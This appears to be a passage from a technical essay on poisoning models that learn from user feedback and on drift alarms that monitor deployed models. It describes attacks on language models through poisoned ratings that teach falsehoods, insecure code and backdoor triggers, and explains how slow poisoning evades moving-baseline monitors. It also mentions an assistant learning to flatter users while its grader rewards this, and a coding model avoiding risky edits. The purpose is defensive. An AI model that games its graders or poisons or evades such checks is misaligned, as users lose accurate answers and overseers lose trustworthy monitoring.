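The alarm never goes off because its baseline already includes the previous week's false votes. If the provider applied the same limit to the change since week 0, the alarm would go off in week 2, when the total rise reaches 10.25%.

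Researchers showed in the 2000s that gradual poisoning works against models that learn continuously. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that learned a computer network's normal traffic each week and looked for attacks the following week. Trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. When the attacker added an average of 10% more traffic to the affected links during the training week, the detector missed 24%. When the attacker increased the traffic by only 5% a week for three weeks, the attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

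### How far an attacker can move a model

Kloft and Laskov calculated how far slow poisoning can shift a very simple detector. The detector averages its training data and accepts any new point within a fixed radius of that average. Accepted points join the training data, so an attacker can gradually move the average by adding points near the edge of the accepted region.

Let n be the number of points the detector starts with, i the number the attacker adds, and D the distance the average has moved, measured in radii. If the detector keeps all its data,

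D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

If it keeps only n points and discards an old one whenever a new one arrives, the attacker can achieve

D = i/n.

With n = 1,000, an attacker needs about 19,000 points to move the average by three radii if the detector keeps all its data, but only 3,000 if it uses a fixed window. As in Adam's simulations of corrupted labels, keeping old data dilutes the bad data but also makes the model slower to adapt to real changes.

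Both formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν and honest users supply the rest, the expected shift never exceeds

ν/(1 − ν),

however long the attack lasts. Each poisoned point moves the average by at most 1/n of a radius, while each honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The pull therefore grows with the shift, and the two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D. An attacker with 10% of the data can move the average by a ninth of a radius and no further.

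Kloft and Laskov tested this on real web traffic with 20 kinds of attack. By their formula, the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. They simulated one that should have needed 15.2%, and it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The bound is accurate, but it applies to a detector based on an average and to honest data whose average doesn't change, and it doesn't carry over to a neural network.

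An attacker's influence depends on their share of the feedback, which can be much larger than their share of the users. If 1% of a service's 100,000 users leave a rating on a given day, 200 fake accounts that each leave one make up 0.2% of the accounts but 17% of that day's ratings.

### Attacks on real systems

The best-documented cases involve email. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) explains that Gmail used clicks on its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons to score senders' reputations and learn new filtering rules. Many users rarely checked their spam folders, so there were few honest "not spam" votes to outweigh false ones.

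Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft had sued a spammer for gaming the filters of Hotmail, its email service. An associate of the spammer had argued that the messages weren't spam because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. The spammer was suspected of having created those users' accounts himself.

In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) found the practice on a far larger scale. In four months of votes at a large webmail provider, they identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers might have hijacked to vote "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't report whether any of them worked. These attempts were big enough to stand out, and a slow campaign would be much less likely to be counted.

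People also use feedback to hurt others. Bursztein cites users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. He advises companies never to penalise anyone based on user reports alone. He also advises them not to assume that whoever benefits from fake likes bought them, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to disguise their activity.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a famous but weaker example. Microsoft took it offline in March 2016 after it posted offensive messages on Twitter. According to The Next Web (2016), the company blamed a coordinated attack on a "specific vulnerability" but didn't explain it, so its statement doesn't establish that Tay had learned the behaviour by training on users' messages. The episode was also sudden rather than gradual.

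### Teaching a chatbot a falsehood with ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested whether one ordinary user's ratings could change what a language model states as fact. The main experiments, described here from the paper's revised version, used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The standard training set had 2,000 rated replies, of which the researchers had poisoned 200. The rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

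The first experiment assumed an attacker who could edit the training data directly. After training, the model chose false statements about invented entities, such as a made-up animal, in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2 to 62.9, so a developer who checked only that score would have had no reason to stop the release.

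The researchers then limited the attacker to an ordinary user's access. This reduced the effect, especially when the model had to answer in its own words:

| Poisoned topic | False or insecure answers, multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Model kept its original answers |
| Financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Model kept its original answers |
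| Computer code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% had the flaw |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the bad one half the time. A result of 51% means that the attack made the model unsure of something it had almost always got right, not that the model had adopted the falsehood. The financial news result is stronger, but the unpoisoned model was already wrong a third of the time.

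Insecure code is the most worrying result because it appeared in open-ended answers, which are closer to how people use a coding assistant. Getting the model to state a new falsehood in its own words took far more poison. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it did so in only 16% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact.

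The training method also seems to matter a lot. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the reported rates were only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. The paper calls the two methods' results comparable, which seems inconsistent with those numbers.

The study shows that the attack is possible in principle, but provides only weak evidence about large commercial chatbots. The researchers did not train any commercial system through its real feedback buttons, and such a system may have safeguards that they couldn't test. They also supplied all the poisoned ratings in a single round of training, so the study doesn't show what happens when an attacker spreads them over many updates.

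### Number or share

A few hundred bad ratings may affect a model even at a large company that collects far more feedback than that. In a small-scale test by Hillel and colleagues, with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the fake financial news 73% of the time.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in much larger experiments. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and gave the larger models more text. The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase, in this case writing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The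 number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a model into an assistant.

The attackers in these experiments wrote the training documents themselves, which a user who can only rate responses can't do. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that documents planted on the web also have to get past the developer's filters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, which made the model switch languages. The effect of a gradual attack might therefore partly fade between updates.

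These results seem to contradict Kloft and Laskov's, in which the share of poisoned data determines whether an attack succeeds. The difference is probably that honest data pull the detector's average back, whereas ordinary documents never contain the trigger phrase and so don't correct the model's response to it. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that clean feedback about other subjects doesn't cancel a consistent signal about one. If so, the share still matters, but it should be measured within feedback on the same topic. One hundred poisoned ratings among 10,000 are 1% of the total, but they may be all of the ratings about a small company.

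More data could still help a developer with a good defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a case right, the number of poisoned examples that the best possible defence can tolerate in a dataset of N examples is roughly proportional to N/n. With ten times as much data, that defence could tolerate about ten times as many poisoned examples. But this is a conjecture about the best possible defence, while Souly and colleagues tested ordinary training. The conjecture also implies that the defence tolerates fewer poisoned examples for cases that take more data to learn.

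### Limiting and weighting accounts

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each further example from the same user less weight. With a limit of five per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply the MIT study's 200 poisoned examples. This defence is easy to add, but it restricts honest experts who report a lot of real errors. Bursztein warns that limits on accounts and internet addresses have created a black market in both. Gmail required new users to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but according to Taylor and colleagues, spammers had people solve the puzzles and still opened thousands of accounts. Limits should work better in a hospital, where each account belongs to a known employee.

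Defenses that remove fake voters don't help when the attacker manipulates honest users' feedback. *The Like Trap* (2026) simulated a recommendation system that followed users' likes, with AI agents as the users. Attackers planted posts in stages, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after 100 rounds of interaction. The likes came from the system's regular users, so there were no fake voters to remove.

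A developer can also estimate which users are reliable. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this at Meta on a model that learned from users' labels to recognise offensive messages. Half of the simulated users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The best method trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the labels in the rest. It dropped users who disagreed with these predictions too often, then dropped any remaining labels that disagreed.

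This cut the final model's error rate from 31% to 12%, compared with 8% for a filter that removed exactly the troll examples. Judging each label separately, without considering who gave it, left an error rate of 19%. When there were no trolls, the method raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%, so it is fairly safe to leave on. But it raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe. The training sets had just 200 messages, so the exact figures may not hold for a large service.

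Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, notes that a coordinated group can overwhelm this kind of filter, because the model that checks the labels has also learned from the group's labels. He proposes having several users rate each message and using a statistical model to infer the correct labels from patterns of agreement. In his experiments this worked even when trolls were the majority, as long as they were consistent. Someone who always answers a yes-or-no question wrongly is as informative as someone who always answers correctly, once the developer knows which is which. The method needs little computing, but it requires several users to rate the same message, and in a private chat only one user sees each message.

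Both approaches may miss a patient attacker. An account that rates honestly on every subject except one will have a good overall record, so a developer would need to estimate each account's reliability by topic as well.

### Robust averages

The mean gives extreme ratings a lot of influence. If seven honest users give a reply two stars and three fake accounts give it five, the mean is 2.9 but the median is still 2. The median is a robust average, one that a minority of extreme values can't move far. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) applied the same idea to the network detector that slow poisoning had defeated. The robust version was much less affected by poisoning and lost little accuracy on clean data.

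Robust methods fail when there are too many attackers, sometimes well short of a majority. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated this system with 10,750 raters. Even when the honest raters were neither polarised nor biased, 20% of raters being bad was enough to break it. Polarisation among the honest raters made the system easier to attack.

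### Fixed tests, narrow topics and delays

Bursztein suggests comparing each new model with the previous one on the same traffic. This can catch a sudden attack, but it can miss slow poisoning because the baseline moves with each new model, as in the "not spam" example. He also recommends a "golden" dataset, a fixed set of carefully checked examples that every new version must get right before release. Slow poisoning can't shift this baseline as long as user feedback never enters the set. The examples go out of date, though, and people have to check the replacements.

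Kloft and Laskov propose a similar safeguard for their detector. The operator measures the detector's false positive rate on clean data kept out of training. If the rate passes a limit, the operator restores a safe earlier state and pauses learning. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid needless alarms from small attacks. But this check limits only the damage that shows up as false positives. An attacker who controls enough of the traffic might still get one kind of attack accepted without much changing how the detector treats other traffic.

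The MIT study's stable TinyMMLU score shows why a fixed test also has to cover narrow topics. If ten questions in a 2,000-question test concern the poisoned topic and the model goes from getting them all right to all wrong, its total score falls by only half a percentage point. Reporting a separate score for each topic would make the change obvious. But the developer doesn't know which topic an attacker will choose, and checking 1,000 topics with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each would produce about ten false alarms per update. A backdoor could pass even these checks, since the model behaves normally unless a question contains the trigger.

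A developer can also check the feedback itself for narrow topics on which a small group of accounts supplies most of the ratings. Such a group deserves a closer look before training, though its members may just be enthusiasts.

Delaying the use of new feedback gives a company time to run these checks and to find fake accounts. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably. A delay alone does little against slow poisoning, because a batch that looks normal today will probably look normal tomorrow. It also makes the model slower to respond. Taylor and colleagues write that a spam campaign can change by the hour. A one-day delay would leave Cursor's coding model learning from reactions to a version up to five releases old.

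### Honest users who disagree

All these filters treat unusual feedback as suspicious, but honest people sometimes give unusual feedback. In the main troll experiment by Ju and colleagues, only 54% of the examples that the best method discarded were troll examples, so the developer would have thrown away nearly as much good feedback as bad. Even a very accurate detector can wrongly flag many honest people. At the 0.17% false positive rate that Ramachandran and colleagues reported, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would flag 170,000 of them.

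The harm is greatest when the minority is right. For example, a sepsis model might work well for adults but raise too many alarms for children. Suppose five nurses on the children's ward keep marking its alerts as wrong, while 95 nurses elsewhere confirm theirs. A filter that has learned from the majority will classify the five nurses as unreliable and discard their corrections, so the next version of the model will keep the error. Robust averaging can have the same effect. In the Community Notes simulations, polarisation and bias among honest raters could block most helpful notes even without attackers.

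Scoring nurses against colleagues on the same ward would avoid this mistake, but it would also make a small group easier for a few fake accounts to dominate. A safer option is to have independent experts check a sample of the disputed feedback before anyone deletes it. That takes staff time, so it may be practical for a hospital with a few hundred corrections a month but not for a chatbot with millions of ratings.

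## Drift alarms and what they compute

Because experts can't check everything, developers also use automatic alarms that run daily or weekly and alert a person only when a metric changes too much. Most of these alarms compare recent data with a baseline. The data they use determine which kinds of degradation they can detect.

| Alarm | Input | Output | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input tests | The cases the model receives | A distance or a p-value | Misses changes in the right answers |
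| Error tracking | Recorded errors | A running total or average | Depends on correct, prompt labels |
| Sequential tests | Recorded errors | An alarm with a known limit on false alarms | Slow to detect small rises |
| Label-free estimates | The model's confidence | Estimated accuracy | Too optimistic if the model is overconfident |
| Behavioural rates | What users and the assistant do | A rate, such as the share of replies edited | The same change can have a good or a bad cause |

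### Comparing inputs

The population stability index (PSI), a common tool in credit scoring, sorts the values of one input into bands. If a share qᵢ of the baseline cases and a share pᵢ of the new cases fall into band i, then

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Suppose half of a hospital's patients used to be over 65. If that share rises to 60%, the PSI is 0.04. If it rises to 75%, the PSI is 0.27, which is above the usual alarm limit of 0.2.

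The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test doesn't need bands. For every value x, it takes the share of old cases at or below x and the share of new cases at or below x, and finds the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|.

It then converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. Developers often set the alarm to go off when the p-value is below 0.05.

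Both methods examine one input at a time, so they can miss a change in how inputs combine. Fever and a slow pulse might each be as common as before but now occur in the same patients. Kernel tests compare whole cases instead. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a function k that is close to 1 for two similar patients and close to 0 for two very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

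If nothing has changed, new patients resemble old ones as much as the old ones resemble each other, and the measured difference is near zero. The software estimates how large a difference chance could produce by shuffling the old and new patients together many times and recalculating. Another option is a classifier test, which trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones and raises an alarm if that model succeeds.

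Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested all of these on a public dataset with 14 inputs. Each daily batch in the 30-day simulation came from the baseline data, so every alarm was false. With 50 cases a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it did so on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. Small batches cause false alarms because they fill the bands unevenly by chance. With ten bands and 50 cases, the PSI of an unchanged input averages about 0.18, so at least one of 14 inputs will almost always exceed 0.2.

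The KS test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size, and it detected the largest shifts in age on up to 90% of days. MMD with its default settings also raised few false alarms, but it detected almost none of the shifts. The KS false alarm rate looks too low, because fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should produce a false alarm on about half of all days. Singh's detailed counts are also identical with and without a correction for multiple tests, although Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms. The finding about PSI and small batches is more reliable.

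### Harmless drift and hidden harm

An input test can correctly detect drift that gives little reason to act. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how this happened at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider that uses a model to predict which patients will need hospital care. In March 2023, its laboratories switched to a new kit for measuring an enzyme called LDH, and Clalit's monitor detected the change in mid-2023. A simulation then showed that even after 18 months, the new kit would have changed only about 1% of patients' risk scores by more than one percentage point, although the same change in a more important input could have done real damage.

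Testing the model's outputs instead of its inputs filters out some harmless drift, because changes the model ignores don't affect its outputs. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicts death in hospital, using past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test for heart attacks. It did find one when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The detector found no overall shift for the COVID-19 pandemic, but with 14-day windows it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

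*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto. A test that combined images and model outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, though with a delay, while the model's average AUC barely changed. The drift may have been harmless, but a stable average can also hide harm. When the researchers simulated a different mix of hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for some individual diagnoses changed more.

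Kore and colleagues also found that the test needed a lot of data. With 4,000 X-rays it could detect a 40% increase in the proportion of male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000.

Input tests can also miss a real decline. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but no input monitor gave a reliable signal. With 22 inputs tested at each step, occasional alarms went off even at the start, and they were unrelated to the amount of drift.

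Input and output drift tests can't show whether a model's predictions are wrong, which matters a lot for feedback loops. In the main intensive-care simulation by Adam and colleagues, the mix of patients stayed the same on average, so an input test would have had nothing to detect. An output test might have detected that the model was predicting more deaths, but not whether those predictions were wrong.

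### Adding up recorded errors

If labels are available, the developer can track errors directly. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is designed for rises that are too small to stand out in any one week. Let eₜ be the error rate in week t, e₀ the baseline, and k the slack, a margin that the method ignores. The running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − e₀ − k),

and the alarm goes off when Sₜ reaches a limit h.

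With a baseline error rate of 10%, a slack of 2 points and a limit of 10 points, a rise in the error rate to 14% adds 14 − 10 − 2 = 2 points to the total each week, so the total reaches the limit in about five weeks. But if the hospital records half of the extra errors as correct, perhaps because busy doctors accepted them, the observed error rate is only 12%. Each week then adds 12 − 10 − 2 = 0 points, and the total doesn't build up.

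| Recorded error rate | Added each week | Time to alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −2 points (the total can't go below 0) | None, except by chance |
| 12% | 0 points | None, except by chance |
| 14% | 2 points | 5 weeks |
| 20% | 8 points | 2 weeks |

At a recorded error rate of 12%, the alarm would eventually go off by chance, because some weeks are worse than average. With 500 labelled cases a week, the average wait would be about 65 weeks by a standard approximation. If the slack were reduced to 1 point, the running total would grow by a point a week at that rate and reach the limit in ten weeks. If doctors accepted all of the extra errors, the recorded rate would stay at 10% and no setting would help.

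Choosing the limit is harder than this example suggests. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM on 48 simulated runs of clinical risk models, with drift added partway through. The runs used three random seeds, which are the starting values for a computer's random number generator. At the middle of three alarm limits, CUSUM missed the drift in eight runs and raised 27 false alarms. One seed accounted for all the false alarms and another for seven of the eight misses, so a developer who tried only one seed could have judged the limit very differently depending on the seed. The paper recommends no default limit and instead advises developers to decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then set the limit using stable data from the site where they use the model.

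Classical CUSUM needs even more information. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* that it requires the distribution of the data both before and after the change, and developers rarely know the distribution after it. The simple version above guesses the size of the change instead, since a slack of 2 points suits a rise of about 4. Statisticians have also adapted CUSUM for patients whose treatment the model influenced.

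DDM, the drift detection method, doesn't need a baseline chosen in advance. After i cases it calculates the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard error, sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It stores the values of pᵢ and sᵢ from the point where their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min.

DDM averages over its whole history, so it detects a change more slowly after a long good record. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 14%. Ignoring random variation, DDM needs about 1,200 more cases to detect the jump if it comes after 1,000 cases, but about 5,000 more if it comes after 100,000.

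ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, avoids this by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two error rates differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it drops the older part and reports a change. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the false alarm rate. With 1,000 cases in each part and δ = 5%, the gap must be about 11 points, so a rise from 10% to 14% would go unnoticed until the window had grown much longer. A refined version that takes account of the variance is more sensitive. After an alarm, ADWIN treats the new error rate as normal, so someone has to act on that alarm, because it may not be repeated.

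### Labels that arrive late

All of these methods have to wait for labels. If each label takes three months to arrive, the CUSUM alarm in the example goes off in week 18 instead of week 5. A hospital that retrains monthly would by then have released about four new versions, some of them trained on data from the faulty one.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* measured this effect with a detector that raised an alarm when precision fell by more than 5%. When labels arrived a week late, the alarms lagged by several steps of about 1.7 days each. When labels arrived a month late, there were no alarms. The simulation covered only about 33 days, so a month's delay left almost no time for an alarm, but according to the paper, a year's delay is the most realistic for mental-health outcomes.

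The first labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative. A bank can learn within months that a borrower has defaulted, but it can't be sure that a five-year loan will be repaid until the end. An error rate based on the earliest outcomes would therefore give too much weight to defaults. Comparing loans of the same age avoids this.

### Checking every day

An ordinary statistical test assumes that the developer decided in advance when to look at the data. A developer who tests a growing dataset ten times at the 5% level has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential tests keep this chance under a fixed limit however often the developer looks.

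Some drift alarms work like a bet. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the error rate is above 12%, and starts with an imaginary stake of $1. Each error multiplies the stake by 1.176 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.976. At an error rate of exactly 12%, the stake stays the same on average, and at a lower rate it tends to shrink. If the error rate is 12% or lower, the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, so reaching $20 is good evidence that the rate is above 12%. This takes about 1,700 cases if the true rate is 14%, and about 230 if it is 20%.

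*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to monitor models whose data shift repeatedly. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method detects larger increases in error sooner, on average.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that ignores harmless drift. It calculates an upper bound U on the model's baseline error from held-out data. After each new label, it calculates a lower bound Lₜ on the average error since release, built to hold at all times at once. The alarm goes off when

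Lₜ > U + ε,

where ε is the rise that the developer is willing to tolerate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen δ, even if the data keep drifting. The test can also use labels that arrive late.

One of their simulations used 1,000 held-out cases, which left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the baseline, and a tolerance of 5 points. With those settings, the limit for a model with a measured error of 10% would be 17.5%. A rise to 14% would never trigger the alarm, so the developer has to be sure that such a rise is tolerable.

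It is hard to tell by eye how much a change in the data will harm a model's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits by blurring them, drawing zigzags over them or moving the digit. Only moving the digit, arguably the mildest of the three changes to a person, consistently raised the error by more than the tolerated ten points.

Averaging since release has the same drawback as DDM. If a model gets 10% of its first 10,000 cases wrong and 20% of later cases wrong, its average error takes another 30,000 cases to reach 17.5%. The developer can speed up detection by starting a new test at every case, but this weakens the guarantee. With δ = 0.1%, the guarantee is only that a false alarm will take at least 1,000 cases to appear on average.

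### Many measures and small groups

A hospital that checks 20 independent measures at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in any given week if it checks them weekly. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of measures, so the hospital tests each one at 0.25%. This reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect.

With a large dataset, even trivial changes become statistically significant. With 100,000 old and 100,000 new cases, the KS test gives a p-value below 0.05 for a gap of about 0.6 percentage points. Requiring a minimum size of change as well as a low p-value avoids most of these alarms.

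*Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices* (Ackerman, Dube and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for choosing what to check. The method uses labelled data to find groups of cases in which the model makes unusually many errors. It then tracks the size of these groups, which requires no new labels. Suppose the model is wrong for 30% of patients in one group and 9% of everyone else. If the group grows from 5% to 15% of patients, overall error should rise from about 10% to 12%. This assumes that the error rate within each group hasn't changed, but a feedback loop could easily change it. The method found an average of 187 such groups in one dataset, so it also needs a correction for multiple tests.

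A model can make large errors for a small group that barely affect its overall figures. *A global log for medical AI* reports on a model that predicts missed appointments at Mount Sinai in New York. Over eight months in 2025, it made 2.9 million predictions, of which 2,122 were for evening appointments. Patients missed 58.5% of these, while the model predicted 31.7%. This gap of nearly 27 percentage points changes the overall average by only about 0.02 points.

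Monitoring the evening appointments separately would reveal the gap, but there were only about nine a day. With the CUSUM settings above, a group with 50 labelled cases a week would produce a false alarm roughly once a year even if its error rate stayed at 10%. A hospital with 30 such groups could expect one about every two weeks. Raising the limit would make false alarms rarer but delay real ones.

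### Estimating accuracy without labels

A model's average confidence gives a quick estimate of its accuracy. If the model is well calibrated and its average confidence is 90%, it should be right about 90% of the time. But *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that after conditions change, average confidence may exceed actual accuracy, in which case this method underestimates the error.

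Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use confidence less literally. Their method, average thresholded confidence, works in two steps:

1. On labelled data, choose a threshold t so that the share of cases with confidence below t equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, t might be 0.65.
2. On new data, estimate the error rate as the share of cases with confidence below t. If 16% fall below 0.65, the estimate is 16%.

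This method was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across a range of image and text datasets. Its estimate can be good even if the model is overconfident throughout, as long as the same threshold continues to work.

No method can estimate a model's accuracy from unlabeled data under every kind of drift. Garg and colleagues prove that accuracy on new data can be known only if the assumptions about the drift determine P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the input. A new definition of sepsis, for example, could make many of a model's answers wrong without changing its confidence.

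Accuracy can be misleading for rare conditions, because a model that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate if 1% of patients are ill. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the model's confidence separately for each class, which also lets them estimate sensitivity and precision. Across six image tasks, their tool reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for outlining structures in scans. They focused on changes in how the images were made, such as a different scanner, which this kind of method handles more easily than a change in diagnosis.

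Another approach checks whether models that fit the old data about equally well start to disagree on new cases. If they do, at least some of them must be wrong. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) developed a version called D3M and tested it on images and healthcare data. D3M doesn't need the training data once the model is in use, but its detection rate varied noticeably between runs.

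Wrong labels also affect label-free estimates, because these methods need labelled data to start from. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the true error rate was 11%, but the recorded rate would be 2% if the hospital stored every flag as correct and later found the 20 missed cases. With a threshold fitted to those records, the estimated error rate would start out 9 percentage points too low.

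A monitor with even a few reliable labels can detect a rise in error that a label-free monitor misses. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to images until a classifier's error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. A sequential test with one labelled image per step raised an alarm at about step 800. Adding 15 images per step with labels predicted by another model brought the alarm forward to about step 760. A label-free monitor from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), designed for models that keep adapting after release, raised no alarm during the experiment.

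### What to track in a language-model assistant

Most requests to a chatbot or coding assistant have no single right answer, so there is no simple error rate to put into CUSUM. Developers can instead take a random sample of conversations and track measures such as how often the assistant refuses a request, how often it agrees with a user's mistaken claim, how much of its output users edit or delete, and how often they complain. The sample should come from all conversations, because the few that users rate are unrepresentative.

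*Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that passes an average of 5% of conversations to a human and should rarely pass on more than 10%. The sample size determines whether such a limit is useful. If the true rate stays at 5%, the rate in a daily sample of 200 conversations will exceed 10% on about one day in a thousand, but the rate in a sample of 20 will exceed it on about one day in 13.

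These rates can show that behaviour has changed, but someone still has to find out whether the change is bad. Refusals may fall because the assistant has become more useful or because it has started to comply with dangerous requests. Edits may fall because the drafts have improved or because users have stopped checking them. Cursor's falling edit rate was useful because its engineers investigated and found the model was avoiding risky edits.

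*A global log for medical AI* also describes a hospital pilot in Vietnam that shows how a single rate can mislead. Clinicians were more likely to ignore a tetanus model's alerts for the sickest patients, even though they more often judged those alerts to reflect true disease. They may have already known how ill these patients were. Counting ignored alerts as errors would have made the model look worst for the patients whose alerts clinicians most often judged correct.

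Agreement between repeated answers can also be measured without labels. At the University of California San Diego, a language model extracts answers from patients' records for a report on sepsis care. In one study, the model answered each question several times. On average, 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed, but only 86.4% agreed when the model had to identify infections, which requires interpreting doctors' notes. The study found no evidence of drift over three months.

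How often a model's answers to the same question agree on the same day provides a baseline for detecting updates. If answers from the same day agree 95% of the time and today's answers agree with last month's only 75% of the time, something other than ordinary randomness probably caused the difference. A same-day comparison would make the GPT-4 exam result that Guan and colleagues cite easier to interpret. High agreement doesn't establish accuracy, though, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

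### When the grader changes too

People can't read thousands of conversations a day, so developers often use a second language model to grade the sample. If the developer updates that grader, the measured rate can change even though the assistant hasn't.

Suppose the assistant wrongly agrees with the user in 10% of conversations. The old grader catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations, so it reports a rate of 12.5%. A new, more lenient grader catches 60% and wrongly flags 2%, so it reports 7.8%. The assistant seems to have improved by more than a third, but only the grader has changed. If the true rate had risen to 15% at the same time, the new grader would report 10.7%, which would still look like an improvement.

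Keeping the grader fixed prevents this mistake, though a fixed grader may become less accurate as users raise new subjects. When the developer replaces the grader, running the old and new graders on the same stored conversations shows how much of the change in scores comes from the grader. If the developer retrains the grader on the same user feedback as the assistant, the assistant may learn to flatter users and the grader may learn to score that flattery highly, so the chart may stay flat while the assistant gets worse.

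The safest check is for people to keep grading a small random sample. The method that Zhang and colleagues use for monitoring combines the two sources. In its simplest form,

estimated rate = grader's rate on the large sample + (human rate − grader's rate) on the small sample.

Suppose the new grader flags 10.7% of a large sample. People also check 200 conversations and find a problem in 15%, while the grader flags 10.5% of the same 200. The estimate is 10.7 + 15 − 10.5 = 15.2%, close to the true 15%. The correction works even with a poor grader, as long as the same version grades both samples and the human judgements are right.

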